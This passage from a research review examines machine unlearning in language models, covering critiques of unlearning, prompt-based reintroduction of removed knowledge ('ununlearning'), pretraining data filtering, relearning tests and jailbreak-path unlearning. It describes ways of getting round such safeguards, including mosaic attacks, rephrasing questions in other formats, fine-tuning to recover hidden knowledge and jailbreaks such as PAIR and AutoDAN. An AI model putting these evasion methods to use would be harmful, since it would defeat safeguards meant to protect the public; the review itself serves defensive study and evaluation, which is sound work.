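Most of the 40% reflects a weak filter, so it supports Cooper and colleagues less than it seems to. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen survivors, and found near-duplicates every time. Under the strictest filter, more of the survivors were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of what they call creative generalisation, where a model produces a passage that neither similar text nor an obvious pattern explains. Thorough deletion therefore comes close to stopping a model from reproducing exact wording, and the hard part is finding everything to delete.

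In a second experiment, the researchers took a recent online post that was almost certainly not in the models' original training data and made many corrupted copies, replacing about half of the tokens in each at random. No copy contained more than a tiny unbroken piece of the original. After training on the copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the post word for word. This is unlikely to happen by chance, since the researchers deliberately made the copies from the original post. But it shows that a search for matching text can miss information that the training data contains.

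### Outputs depend on prompts, and harm depends on people

Another mismatch is between a model and its outputs, since removing a person's data from the model may not keep sensitive information about them out of what it generates. Cooper and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. A user then gives the model public details about that person, such as their address and age, and asks about their health. The model has learned from similar people's records how such details relate to illness, so it may still reveal something sensitive about the person.

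A language model's answer depends on both its parameters and its prompt. A user can therefore give the model deleted information again by including it in a prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues argue.

Researchers usually judge unlearning by a model's answers to a set of prompts. A correct answer about a fact the model was meant to forget can be good evidence that the knowledge survives. But even if every answer is wrong, the test can't prove that the knowledge is gone, because another prompt might recover it.

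The fourth mismatch is between outputs and what people do with them. People can use harmless answers for harmful ends, and no change to a model can control what they do after reading its reply. This is clearly true, but it applies equally to refusal training and content filters, and even to chemistry textbooks. It is a good reason not to call an unlearned model safe, but it doesn't make any other safeguard preferable to unlearning.

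### Side effects

The last mismatch is that unlearning can affect other knowledge in unintended and unpredictable ways. Unlike the others, this claim is almost entirely empirical. The definition of unlearning doesn't require damage to other knowledge, and the amount of damage varies a lot between methods.

RMU supports the claim, since it reduced two models to about chance on ordinary virology. *Deep Ignorance* gives some evidence against it. The stronger of its two filters discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training set, yet O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology, which they tested with 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects and with tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Ko and colleagues showed that standard tests can miss large gaps, so this doesn't prove that filtering had no side effects. But it does suggest that developers can reduce side effects,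 whereas no engineering can remove the difference between what a model outputs and how people use it.

### School chemistry and the user's own knowledge

Cooper and colleagues then apply the mismatches to safety. They respond to claims like the one in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making weapons.

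They accept that developers can sometimes remove dangerous material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, before training. But they think most of the risk comes from latent information. For example, a model could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from secondary-school chemistry. Developers could not remove the materials for that derivation without removing school chemistry, which would make the model much less useful.

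How serious this problem is depends on how well models can combine scattered facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training models on hints that never stated the conclusion. One model, trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, identified the city as Paris. Others, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could say whether the coin was biased. These were leading models at the time, and they did this without writing out any reasoning.

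Still, naming a city is much easier than working out how to make a weapon. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had read plenty of ordinary science, but they did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions in which the researchers scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options and guess. If general science were enough to reconstruct the missing knowledge, the models should have done better.

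This result deserves only limited weight, because many WMDP questions ask for specific findings that nobody could deduce from a textbook, and because a 6.9-billion-parameter model is small and reasons poorly. A model that reasons better needs less of the answer spelled out in its training data, so the school-chemistry argument should get stronger as models improve.

Cooper and colleagues' other argument is that whether an answer is dangerous depends on what the user already knows, which the developer can't see when deciding what the model should forget. Suppose someone already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but can't follow part of it. A model that explains the difficult step has helped, even if it could never have produced the recipe. That step might be a single chemical reaction that is harmless by itself.

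Cooper and colleagues note that companies' safety policies often define a model's risks partly by who is using it. Under an early version of OpenAI's policy, for example, risk depended partly on whether a model would give meaningful help to someone with basic training in a relevant field. WMDP measures only what the model knows, so a low score may not reflect much of the risk from a user who already knows half of the answer. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a chatbot helps such a user more than a search engine would, although a developer would need to know that before deciding how much useful chemistry knowledge to remove.

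### Specific goals, whole systems and reasonable efforts

Cooper and colleagues advise judging each unlearning method against a specific goal, and they do not conclude that developers should abandon unlearning. A method that satisfies a deletion request may do nothing to address copyright concerns, and one that suppresses hazardous answers may not satisfy a deletion request. They suspect that people who ask for removal often want suppression, and that researchers who hope to influence policy might do better to work on suppression.

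They also recommend looking at the whole system around a model. A company that runs its own model can check prompts before they reach the model and outputs before they reach the user. But a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system still contains information about him even if all of it has been removed from the model.

The advice is much less useful for open-weight models, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone can run them without a filter. The developer can only change the model or its training data, so these models need unlearning the most. They are also the models on which an attacker can most easily reverse it.

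Finally, they want judges and regulators to expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. A company that removes the data it can find and suppresses related outputs should not face enormous fines just because the model still produces something similar. This standard suits copyright better than weapons. A court can compensate an artist for the occasional infringing picture, but compensation would do little to remedy an epidemic. For the most severe harms, a developer may have to withhold a model even after making every reasonable effort.

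These arguments all reflect a doubt that anyone can build a model that does "everything but X". The computer scientist Ed Felten criticised a similar idea about computers, which he called the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. Nobody has found a simple way to build a PC that runs every program except the harmful ones, and Cooper and colleagues think general-purpose AI has the same problem. They add that technical solutions are unlikely to improve much soon, but that forecast doesn't follow from the five mismatches. The first four would remain however good the methods became, and better methods could reduce the fifth, side effects.

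### A more hopeful view of the same problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, listed many of the same practical problems four months earlier. They found that unlearning often needs training data the developer no longer has, that it is slow on large models, and that researchers lack agreed ways to measure what remains. They also reported that unlearning one concept can affect related ones. For example, an image generator that unlearns Van Gogh's style may get worse at Monet's.

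Under the heading "Forget or Lie?", Zhou and colleagues examine what a model says about something it has forgotten. After the Harry Potter experiment, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. The researchers consider such inventions unacceptable when people use models as sources of facts, and want the model to explain that the information is missing.

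It is sensible to want a model to admit that it no longer has some information, but this conflicts with complete forgetting. A model can explain that it no longer has information about Harry Potter only if it still recognises the name. *Position* says that a model retrained without the books might invent answers too, since it would lack the evidence to do better. A developer may therefore have to choose between honest answers and complete removal.

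Zhou and colleagues differ from Cooper and colleagues mainly in what they expect from further research. They treat the limitations as engineering problems and propose ways to reduce the side effects, such as limiting how far the parameters can move from their original values. Because the forget set is usually small, they expect that a model retrained without it should have parameters close to the original's. That expectation is doubtful, because even two training runs on the same data can end with quite different parameters. And if a model stays very close to the original, it may well keep the knowledge.

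Their other proposal is gradient surgery, which removes the part of each forgetting update that works against the retain set. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the retain set's update points in the direction (0, 1) while the forget set's points in the direction (1, −1). The −1 opposes the retain set's update, so gradient surgery removes it and leaves (1, 0). The model can then forget without directly undoing what the retain set is meant to preserve.

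By the same arithmetic, if the forget set's update pointed in the direction (0, −1), exactly opposite to the retain set's, gradient surgery would remove all of it and the model would forget nothing. This is a simple version of the school-chemistry problem. Gradient surgery can help when harmful and useful knowledge depend on partly different parameters, but it can't separate them when they depend on the same ones.

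Zhou and colleagues also call for harder tests. For instance, a model that has unlearned Van Gogh should fail to reproduce his style when the prompt mentions only *Starry Night*. Their suggestion to combine forgetting and general ability in a single weighted score seems less wise, because RMU's small drop on MMLU already obscured a collapse in virology, and a combined score would obscure more.

The two papers disagree most clearly about filters. Zhou and colleagues prefer unlearning because attackers can often bypass a filter, whereas erased knowledge could not leak. Cooper and colleagues reply, in effect, that most current methods don't erase the knowledge. If they are right, unlearning loses its main advantage over a filter, and the choice depends on which one stops more attacks with fewer drawbacks.

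### Whether a defence needs a guarantee

Defenders of unlearning can accept all five mismatches and still want to use it. A safeguard can be worth using without a guarantee, and no other safeguard for language models offers one either. The useful comparison is between a model with unlearning and the same model without it. Some methods, such as Safe Unlearning, did well on that comparison in their inventors' tests.

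The critics largely grant this. Cooper and colleagues write that unlearning "may offer limited benefits" for law and policy, and that it can perhaps make some unsafe outputs less likely. *Position* agrees that preventing disclosure is often sufficient when the aim is only to control what a model says. A company that wants its chatbot to stop explaining how to make bombs has that aim. For this purpose, the chatbot doesn't need to match a retrained model, so the difference between removal and suppression matters only if someone can exploit it.

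## Why forgotten knowledge can return through the prompt

Even if unlearning completely removed some knowledge from a model, a user could give it back by typing it into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues made this argument at Google DeepMind in 2024. Five of the nine researchers later co-wrote the paper by Cooper and colleagues, which relies on the same argument.

The argument depends on *in-context learning*, a model's use of information in the prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a model can often play a card game that was not in its training data if the prompt includes the rules. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of knowledge by this route "ununlearning", and they also use the word when the prompt supplies knowledge the model never had. They apply the argument only to content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something. The argument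 would be weaker for privacy, because a user who can type in someone's phone number already knows it.

### The argument step by step

Shumailov and colleagues argue informally, but the reasoning comes down to these steps:

1. A developer wants a model to be unable to do a forbidden task, and removes the knowledge specific to that task.
2. That knowledge builds on more basic knowledge, which permitted tasks also need.
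3. The developer therefore has to leave the basic knowledge in the model.
4. The model can learn a new concept from a description in the prompt and reason with it.
5. A user can describe the forbidden concept in terms of the basic knowledge that remains.
6. The model can therefore do the forbidden task again, so unlearning alone does not prevent it.

They write the result as

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

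When the prompt begins with the right text, a model that has unlearned forbidden material responds much as the original model did.

The main example in "UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, the concepts built from them. The axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops.

| Concept | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | Has ears, eyes and a tail |
| Tiger | A cat that is big and striped |
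| Zebra | Big, striped and gallops |

If a developer perfectly removes the forbidden concept of a tiger from a model, a user can still write that a "glorp" is a big, striped cat and ask about glorps. To prevent this, the developer could remove "big" or "striped", but the model would then lose its concept of zebras. Removing "cat" would remove the model's knowledge of ordinary cats, and the user could still rebuild that concept from ears, eyes and tails.

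The example makes step 5 look easier than it often is, because in this small world the definition of a tiger is complete. Real tigers also have a diet and a habitat, which nobody could work out from "big, striped cat". If a developer removed those facts, the user would have to supply each of them. The argument is therefore stronger for knowledge that follows from what the model retains than for facts that people had to discover by observation or experiment.

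In the paper's other illustration, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe from its remaining chemistry knowledge. This case is more worrying because the model produces the method when the user supplies only a goal. But removing a word is a very weak form of unlearning. RMU's biology forget set, by comparison, consists of research papers, so it targets the findings in them.

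Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument and these illustrations but ran no experiment. They rely on earlier research into in-context learning for step 4, and they concede that models can't perfectly solve every task from a description.

### Exact unlearning and content filters

The argument also applies to exact unlearning. A model retrained without any text about tigers still knows about cats, size and stripes, and can still learn from its prompt. The definition of exact unlearning compares models at the end of training, so it doesn't limit what they can learn from a user afterwards.

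Shumailov and colleagues also infer that no method can remove forbidden knowledge better than never training on it, so approximate methods can only make the problem worse. This is plausible if the aim is to remove knowledge. But a developer who wants to prevent harmful answers could also use a method that damages the model's ability to use information in its prompt, as some approximate methods do.

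*UnUnlearning* concludes that developers need content filters on both queries and responses. Unlearning can control what a model learns in training, but catching someone who later reintroduces the knowledge in a prompt requires ongoing checks.

Filters are unlikely to solve the problem completely, because whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. An attacker can also use a mosaic attack, splitting a forbidden task into questions that look harmless and combining the answers. Another option is to teach the model that certain subjects are off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model refuses to help make one chemical but not another, a malicious user learns which one is worth pursuing.

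Their conclusion is modest, since they call unlearning an incomplete solution and leave room for using it alongside filters.

### How much the user has to supply

How much a model helps with misuse depends on how much of the forbidden knowledge the user must already have. A user who pastes in complete instructions gains little when the model repeats them, while one who supplies only a goal, as in the bomb illustration, gets almost all of the knowledge from the model. Many real cases would fall in between, such as a user who has found a technical paper and needs the model to explain it.

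O'Brien and colleagues start from nearly the opposite intuition to Shumailov and colleagues. They think a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses. They also point out that if a model could find harmful information with a search tool, the user could usually have searched for it without the model.

The two views are compatible if they concern different users. A novice may not know what is missing, where to find it or whether a source is reliable, and a model that has unlearned the subject can't correct a bad source. Unlearning would make misuse considerably harder for this person. It would do much less to stop the user Cooper and colleagues imagine, who already has a recipe and needs help with one step.

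Search tools reduce the difference between a model that has unlearned something and one that still knows it, because a model that can look things up doesn't need the user to find the right document. O'Brien and colleagues say the user could have done the search, but the user might not have understood the results or known how to combine them.

### Filtering the training data

The best test of the argument is a model that never learned the forbidden knowledge and so cannot have any of it hidden in its parameters. Models trained on filtered data come close to this.

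O'Brien and colleagues built their filters from a list of keywords that another language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two keywords. The weaker one did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but for the final 50 billion it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which sorted them by meaning and kept the harmless ones. This reduced the share of documents removed in the final phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

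Another group had more limited success with a broader range of weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data of Anthropic's models. This removed 33% of a model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities, without harming its useful capabilities.

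Filtering whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article, or discard the article because of that sentence. A model can learn even from small fragments. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents with occasional French phrases, and found that suitable prompts could get it to produce some basic French.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost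 only a little knowledge of biology. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

These results depend heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced a few labelling errors, filtering became much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but then the models also lost some permitted knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also calls getting good labels at scale the critical challenge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering can be expensive and can lower the quality of the training data. It also says that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

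### Giving filtered models the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous information from a prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

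The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on the open-book version. This supports step 4, since even a fairly small model could use information that the filters had kept out of its training. But the abstract contained the answer, so the test measured reading more than reasoning, and a malicious user with the same abstract would hardly have needed the model. The experiment confirms that a model can repeat or rephrase a dangerous text in its prompt without having learned the material in training. It doesn't show whether a model could work out a dangerous method from a bare description, as in the bomb illustration.

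Some evidence on this comes from programming, a harmless subject. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe models trained on text published before 1931, decades before the programming language Python existed. The researchers showed the models a few example Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models solved some of the problems. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function, which differs only in subtracting five instead of adding it.

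This was a small step, but the answer was not in the prompt. The model had to connect the examples with something it had learned earlier, that subtraction undoes addition. This is much closer to what Shumailov and colleagues had in mind than the open-book test was, although changing a plus sign to a minus sign is far easier than designing a weapon.

Models reason much better now than they did in 2024, so the user has to supply less information. That strengthens both this argument and the one about school chemistry. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in its prompt, perhaps ones it found with a search tool. Their own models were too small to test this.

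They think filtering the data would still help, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length to reconstruct it. If it writes out that reasoning, a company that runs its own model has much more text to check with a content filter. But the models in *Connecting the Dots* drew their conclusions without writing out any steps.

### Unlearned models that cannot use the prompt

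O'Brien and colleagues also gave the open-book test to models treated with Circuit Breaker, which changes a model's activations for harmful text. These models often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. An approximate method could therefore block answers drawn from the prompt, which leaving out the training data could not do. However, no defence they tested withstood further training combined with the open-book prompt.

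Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found a similar effect with TOFU's invented authors. They made two models unlearn 5% of the material, then asked the models about it with the correct answer in the prompt. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1.

| Method | Gemma-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| RMU with added context training | 0.99 | 0.97 |
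| NPO | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| NPO with added context training | 0.98 | 0.95 |

After ordinary RMU, the models could hardly use the answer when the prompt contained it, and they sometimes produced gibberish. Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because someone who pastes in their own records expects the model to read them. They corrected it by also training the model to match the original model's responses whenever the prompt contained the forgotten fact. RMU's score stayed at about zero when the fact was not in the prompt.

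A developer can therefore choose, to some extent, whether an unlearned model can use forgotten information when it appears in the prompt. The developer would probably want the model to have this ability for private or copyrighted material. For weapons knowledge, the inability that Peng and colleagues call a defect is a useful safeguard, though it would also stop the model from helping a virologist read a paper.

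A small test from November 2026 also suggests that retraining is not the strongest defence against this kind of prompt. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 40 questions about fictitious authors after putting other facts about the same authors in the prompt. The retrained model's answers overlapped with the forgotten answers more than the answers from three of the five other methods did. Some of this overlap may have come from names and phrases in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model worked out the answers.

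In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) put related questions and their correct answers before each WMDP biology question, instead of supplying the missing information. For four of the five unlearning methods they tested, scores stayed near chance or fell towards it. Several of these scores were identical, which suggests the models had started choosing the same letter every time. If so, the examples had disrupted the models' answers, and the low scores are weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

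The exception was ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that suggest expertise in the forbidden subject. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy after ELM was 26.6% without examples in the prompt. It rose to 39.7% with examples from the hazardous set and to 55.8% with ordinary school and college biology questions. The original model scored 65.9%. The effect was much smaller on Llama-3-8B. Ordinary biology questions are unlikely to have taught Zephyr the hazardous answers, so much of that knowledge was probably still in its parameters.

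## Is the knowledge removed or only suppressed?

As the test of ELM suggests, a model can score close to chance on a subject and still retain a lot of knowledge about it. Defenders of unlearning usually claim that it removes knowledge as well as lowering scores. Lu and colleagues designed Eraser to remove the harmful knowledge that jailbreaks exploit, and *From Theft to Bomb-Making* attributes the success of Safe Unlearning to the removal of such knowledge. But their experiments mostly measure whether harmful answers appear, and a model can stop giving an answer while retaining the knowledge behind it.

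According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, methods that change a model's parameters rest on the assumption that the model's output probabilities on a held-out set of questions and answers are enough to show what it still knows.

### What the usual tests can show

A company can sensibly use attack success rate to measure how often its chatbot would give harmful answers under particular attacks, but the measure doesn't show why a rate is low. The model may lack the knowledge, recognise the request and refuse, or be too damaged to answer, as probably happened when Lu and colleagues made a model unlearn random text.

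*From Theft to Bomb-Making* measures how much a model has unlearned by its perplexity on fixed harmful answers. This measure seems closer to the knowledge itself, but it depends on the wording of those answers, and a model might still give the same instructions in other words. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to training against chosen answers because forgetting those tokens is not the same as removing the knowledge behind them.

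The two measures can also give conflicting results. The table shows results from *From Theft to Bomb-Making* for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions not in the training data.

| Training | Success of forced openings | Success of PAIR | Perplexity of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87% | 80% | 1.71 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 88% | 69% | 1.74 |
| DPO with a large β | 12% | 48% | 2.2 |
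| RMU | 0% | 9% | 33,700 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 15% | 589,000 |

The researchers point out that high perplexity mostly goes with low attack success, but there are exceptions. DPO with a large β stopped most forced-opening attacks while barely raising the perplexity. RMU resisted PAIR at least as well as Safe Unlearning did, though its perplexity was much lower.

The largest perplexities also fit suppression better than removal. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000 on any text. A model that had never learned to make a bomb could still predict ordinary English, so its perplexity on the instructions would be far lower. Unless a few extreme answers inflate the average, Safe Unlearning made harmful answers less likely than random guessing would. The model still writes normally about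 other subjects, so it must distinguish harmful text from the rest.

Openings such as "Here are some steps to consider" also became improbable after harmful questions, so part of the effect is on the form of a helpful answer. But the openings can't explain the whole rise in perplexity. If a 100-token answer had a perplexity of 1.71 and the probability of just one token fell to one in 100 billion, the perplexity would rise to only about 2.2, so many other words must have become improbable too. Safe Unlearning also passed the test of forced openings, but a model could pass by recognising the harmful content after the opening and stopping there.

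Yang and colleagues propose to measure knowledge by a model's *energy* instead. Before a model assigns probabilities, it computes a score z for every token v in its vocabulary V. In its simplest form, the energy is

$$E = -\log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}$$

Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer. With three tokens, scores of (5, 1, 1) give an energy of −5.04 and scores of (1, 1, 1) give −2.10, which fits their interpretation. But scores of (5, 5, 5) give −6.10, the lowest of the three, even though all the tokens are then equally likely. They also train models to reach a chosen energy on the forgotten material, so a high energy afterwards may show only that the training worked.

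Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't depend on how a model words its answer, since the model only has to choose a letter. But a model can score at chance because it no longer processes the question properly. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text, so it could prevent a model from using an answer that is still in its parameters.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even perfect results on such tests would not prove that the knowledge had been removed. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost identical. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the model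 had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

### Forgetting that depends on the question

Changing the form of a question is sometimes enough to recover the missing knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make models forget facts about 200 famous people, such as the year of Stephen King's birth. They tested the models with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose answers the model had to spell out character by character.

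The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, relative to its original value. Refusal tuning and DPO trained the model on questions and answers, while gradient ascent and NPO trained it on ordinary text.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
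| DPO | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |

Refusal tuning worked best on the format used in its training and had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent and NPO carried over well from ordinary text to direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less well to answers that used different tokens. Ye and colleagues suspect that these methods mainly break associations between tokens. For example, they may have made "1947" unlikely after a mention of King without making the letter "A" less likely when it stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question.

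Another possibility is that the model stores some facts separately for different formats, so unlearning did remove one copy. Either way, a user could still get the fact by asking differently. Ye and colleagues assumed a very weak attacker, who can only send simple questions and uses no jailbreak.

Unlearning can also appear to succeed because it damages the model generally. On a Mistral model, NPO cut the probability of correct spelled-out answers by 79.5% for the facts it was meant to remove and by 71.6% for facts the model was supposed to keep.

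Ye and colleagues' own method, ROCR, changes what the model associates with a name. For example, it can redirect "Stephen King" to the model's internal representation of Donald Trump, so that questions about King draw on knowledge about Trump. ROCR takes seconds and did better than the other four methods on all four formats with Llama-3. But the facts about King may still be in the parameters, since ROCR changes only how the model reaches them. Afterwards, the model still gave the correct multiple-choice answer a probability of about 54%, down from 71%.

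### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a precise definition of removal. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removed the answer, the final parameters should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model trained in a world where the other year was correct. In symbols,

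$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

Y is the correct answer, and θ and U(θ) are the model's parameters before and after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the two years were equally likely beforehand, parameters that fully determined the answer would carry one bit of information about it, and removal would reduce this to zero. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data.

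Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it. They randomly divide the forgotten facts into two groups, retrain the unlearned model on one group, and then ask it about the other. The facts are as independent as possible, so learning the first group should not teach the model the second. If the model can then answer questions about the second group, it must have known the answers before retraining.

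When a model in an ordinary relearning test recovers a fact after training on closely related material, researchers can't easily tell whether the model had kept the fact or learned it again from that training.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama-3-8B on the dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on incorrect answers. For the main results, they used only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were meant to keep. Unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. They then calculated

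$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there, although the rate slightly overstates how much came back, because guessing among four choices scores 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 80% of the original's margin over guessing.

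Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates, so the retain term was not what prevented removal. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes could barely read the answers from this model's activations, so a failed probe is weak evidence of removal. Łucki and colleagues (2024) likewise found that knowledge often survives unlearning.

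Deeb and Roger got a different result with artificial facts. They trained the model on random birth years for invented people and then applied unlearning to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods. A model never trained on the birth years reached a similar accuracy, at most 31.2%, after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those made by the original training. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to be cautious about TOFU, which also relies on invented facts.

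To check that retraining can recover hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden rather than removed. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on those years from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it back to 83%.

One test retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts and measures how many of the others it recovers. A high recovery rate can show that the knowledge was only hidden, but a low one can't prove that it was removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some might not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't suit broad abilities such as programming.

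Testing for hidden knowledge by retraining is harder with jailbreak defences because harmful answers often share steps. Researchers could still retrain a model defended by Eraser or Safe Unlearning on some of the unlearned answers, then ask it for specific facts that those answers neither state nor imply. They would need to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, so that they could tell hidden knowledge from facts the defended model had just learned or could guess.

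Eraser may not remove much knowledge. Lu and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small correction that is added to them. The correction can change what the model does with its knowledge, but the original parameters remain unchanged.

### Jailbreak paths and JPU

Wang and colleagues found that jailbreaks against an Eraser-trained model mainly use parameters that unlearning did not erase. They then traced how these parameters work together across layers and found that jailbreaks and plain harmful questions take different routes through the middle layers, but converge towards the final layers, where the harmful answer emerges. This suggests that Eraser did not remove the knowledge, because a model without it should not be able to produce the answer.

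Their remedy is Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), which they presented at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. JPU repeats three steps during training:

1. It collects jailbreak prompts that the current model does not reliably refuse, and creates variations of them.
2. It finds the connections that contribute most to the word "Sure", a common start to a compliant answer, but contribute little to ordinary answers.
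3. It adjusts those connections so that the model refuses and its activations resemble those for a safe response, while further training on harmless text protects its other abilities.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, JPU cut the success rate of a mixed set of jailbreaks from 21.15% to 4.44%, while CKU, the best competing method, cut it to 8.15%. The improvement was much smaller on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where JPU cut the rate from 16.43% to 12.20% and CKU cut it to 14.10%. JPU also reduced over-refusal, from 28.80% to 22.40% on Llama-2 and from 3.20% to 1.60% on Llama-3, and MT-Bench scores hardly fell.

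The mixed-jailbreak results probably overstate how well JPU resists jailbreaks, because its training questions came from the same set of 50 as the test questions. On the reworded AdvExtent questions, AutoDAN still succeeded against JPU 11.59% of the time on Llama-2 and 11.15% on Llama-3. CKU did slightly better on Llama-3, at 9.83%.

When Wang and colleagues had JPU adjust randomly chosen parameters instead, the attack success rate returned almost to that of the undefended model. This is stronger evidence that the jailbreak paths matter than the original overlap measurements were. But JPU has no forget loss, and no part of it is designed to remove the knowledge at the end of the path. Wang and colleagues describe JPU as reprogramming the model's circuitry rather than destroying it. Despite its name, JPU is a suppression method, and it did better than Eraser on every jailbreak test they ran.

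### Judging a method by its aim

*SoK*, a 2025 survey of unlearning for language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues, classifies methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress its effects. Cooper and colleagues classify them by whether they target the parameters or the outputs. Researchers often use gradient ascent to remove knowledge, but its effect can differ from that intention because, although it changes the parameters, its loss depends only on the probabilities of certain outputs.

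Ren and colleagues review evidence that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression, and they ask whether true removal is necessary or even achievable. Their classification helps decide which test of a method is fair, though it can't show what the method does. Eraser is meant to remove knowledge, so it should be given a test like Deeb and Roger's. For JPU, resistance to a wide range of prompts is a more suitable standard. Deeb and Roger similarly ask researchers to state whether they are attempting removal or suppression.

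The 2024 position papers also acknowledge that safety may not require removing the knowledge. A model that still contains it could resist jailbreaks if the knowledge is hard enough to reach. But this resistance is difficult to confirm, because nobody can try every jailbreak and researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist them.

### Distillation after unlearning

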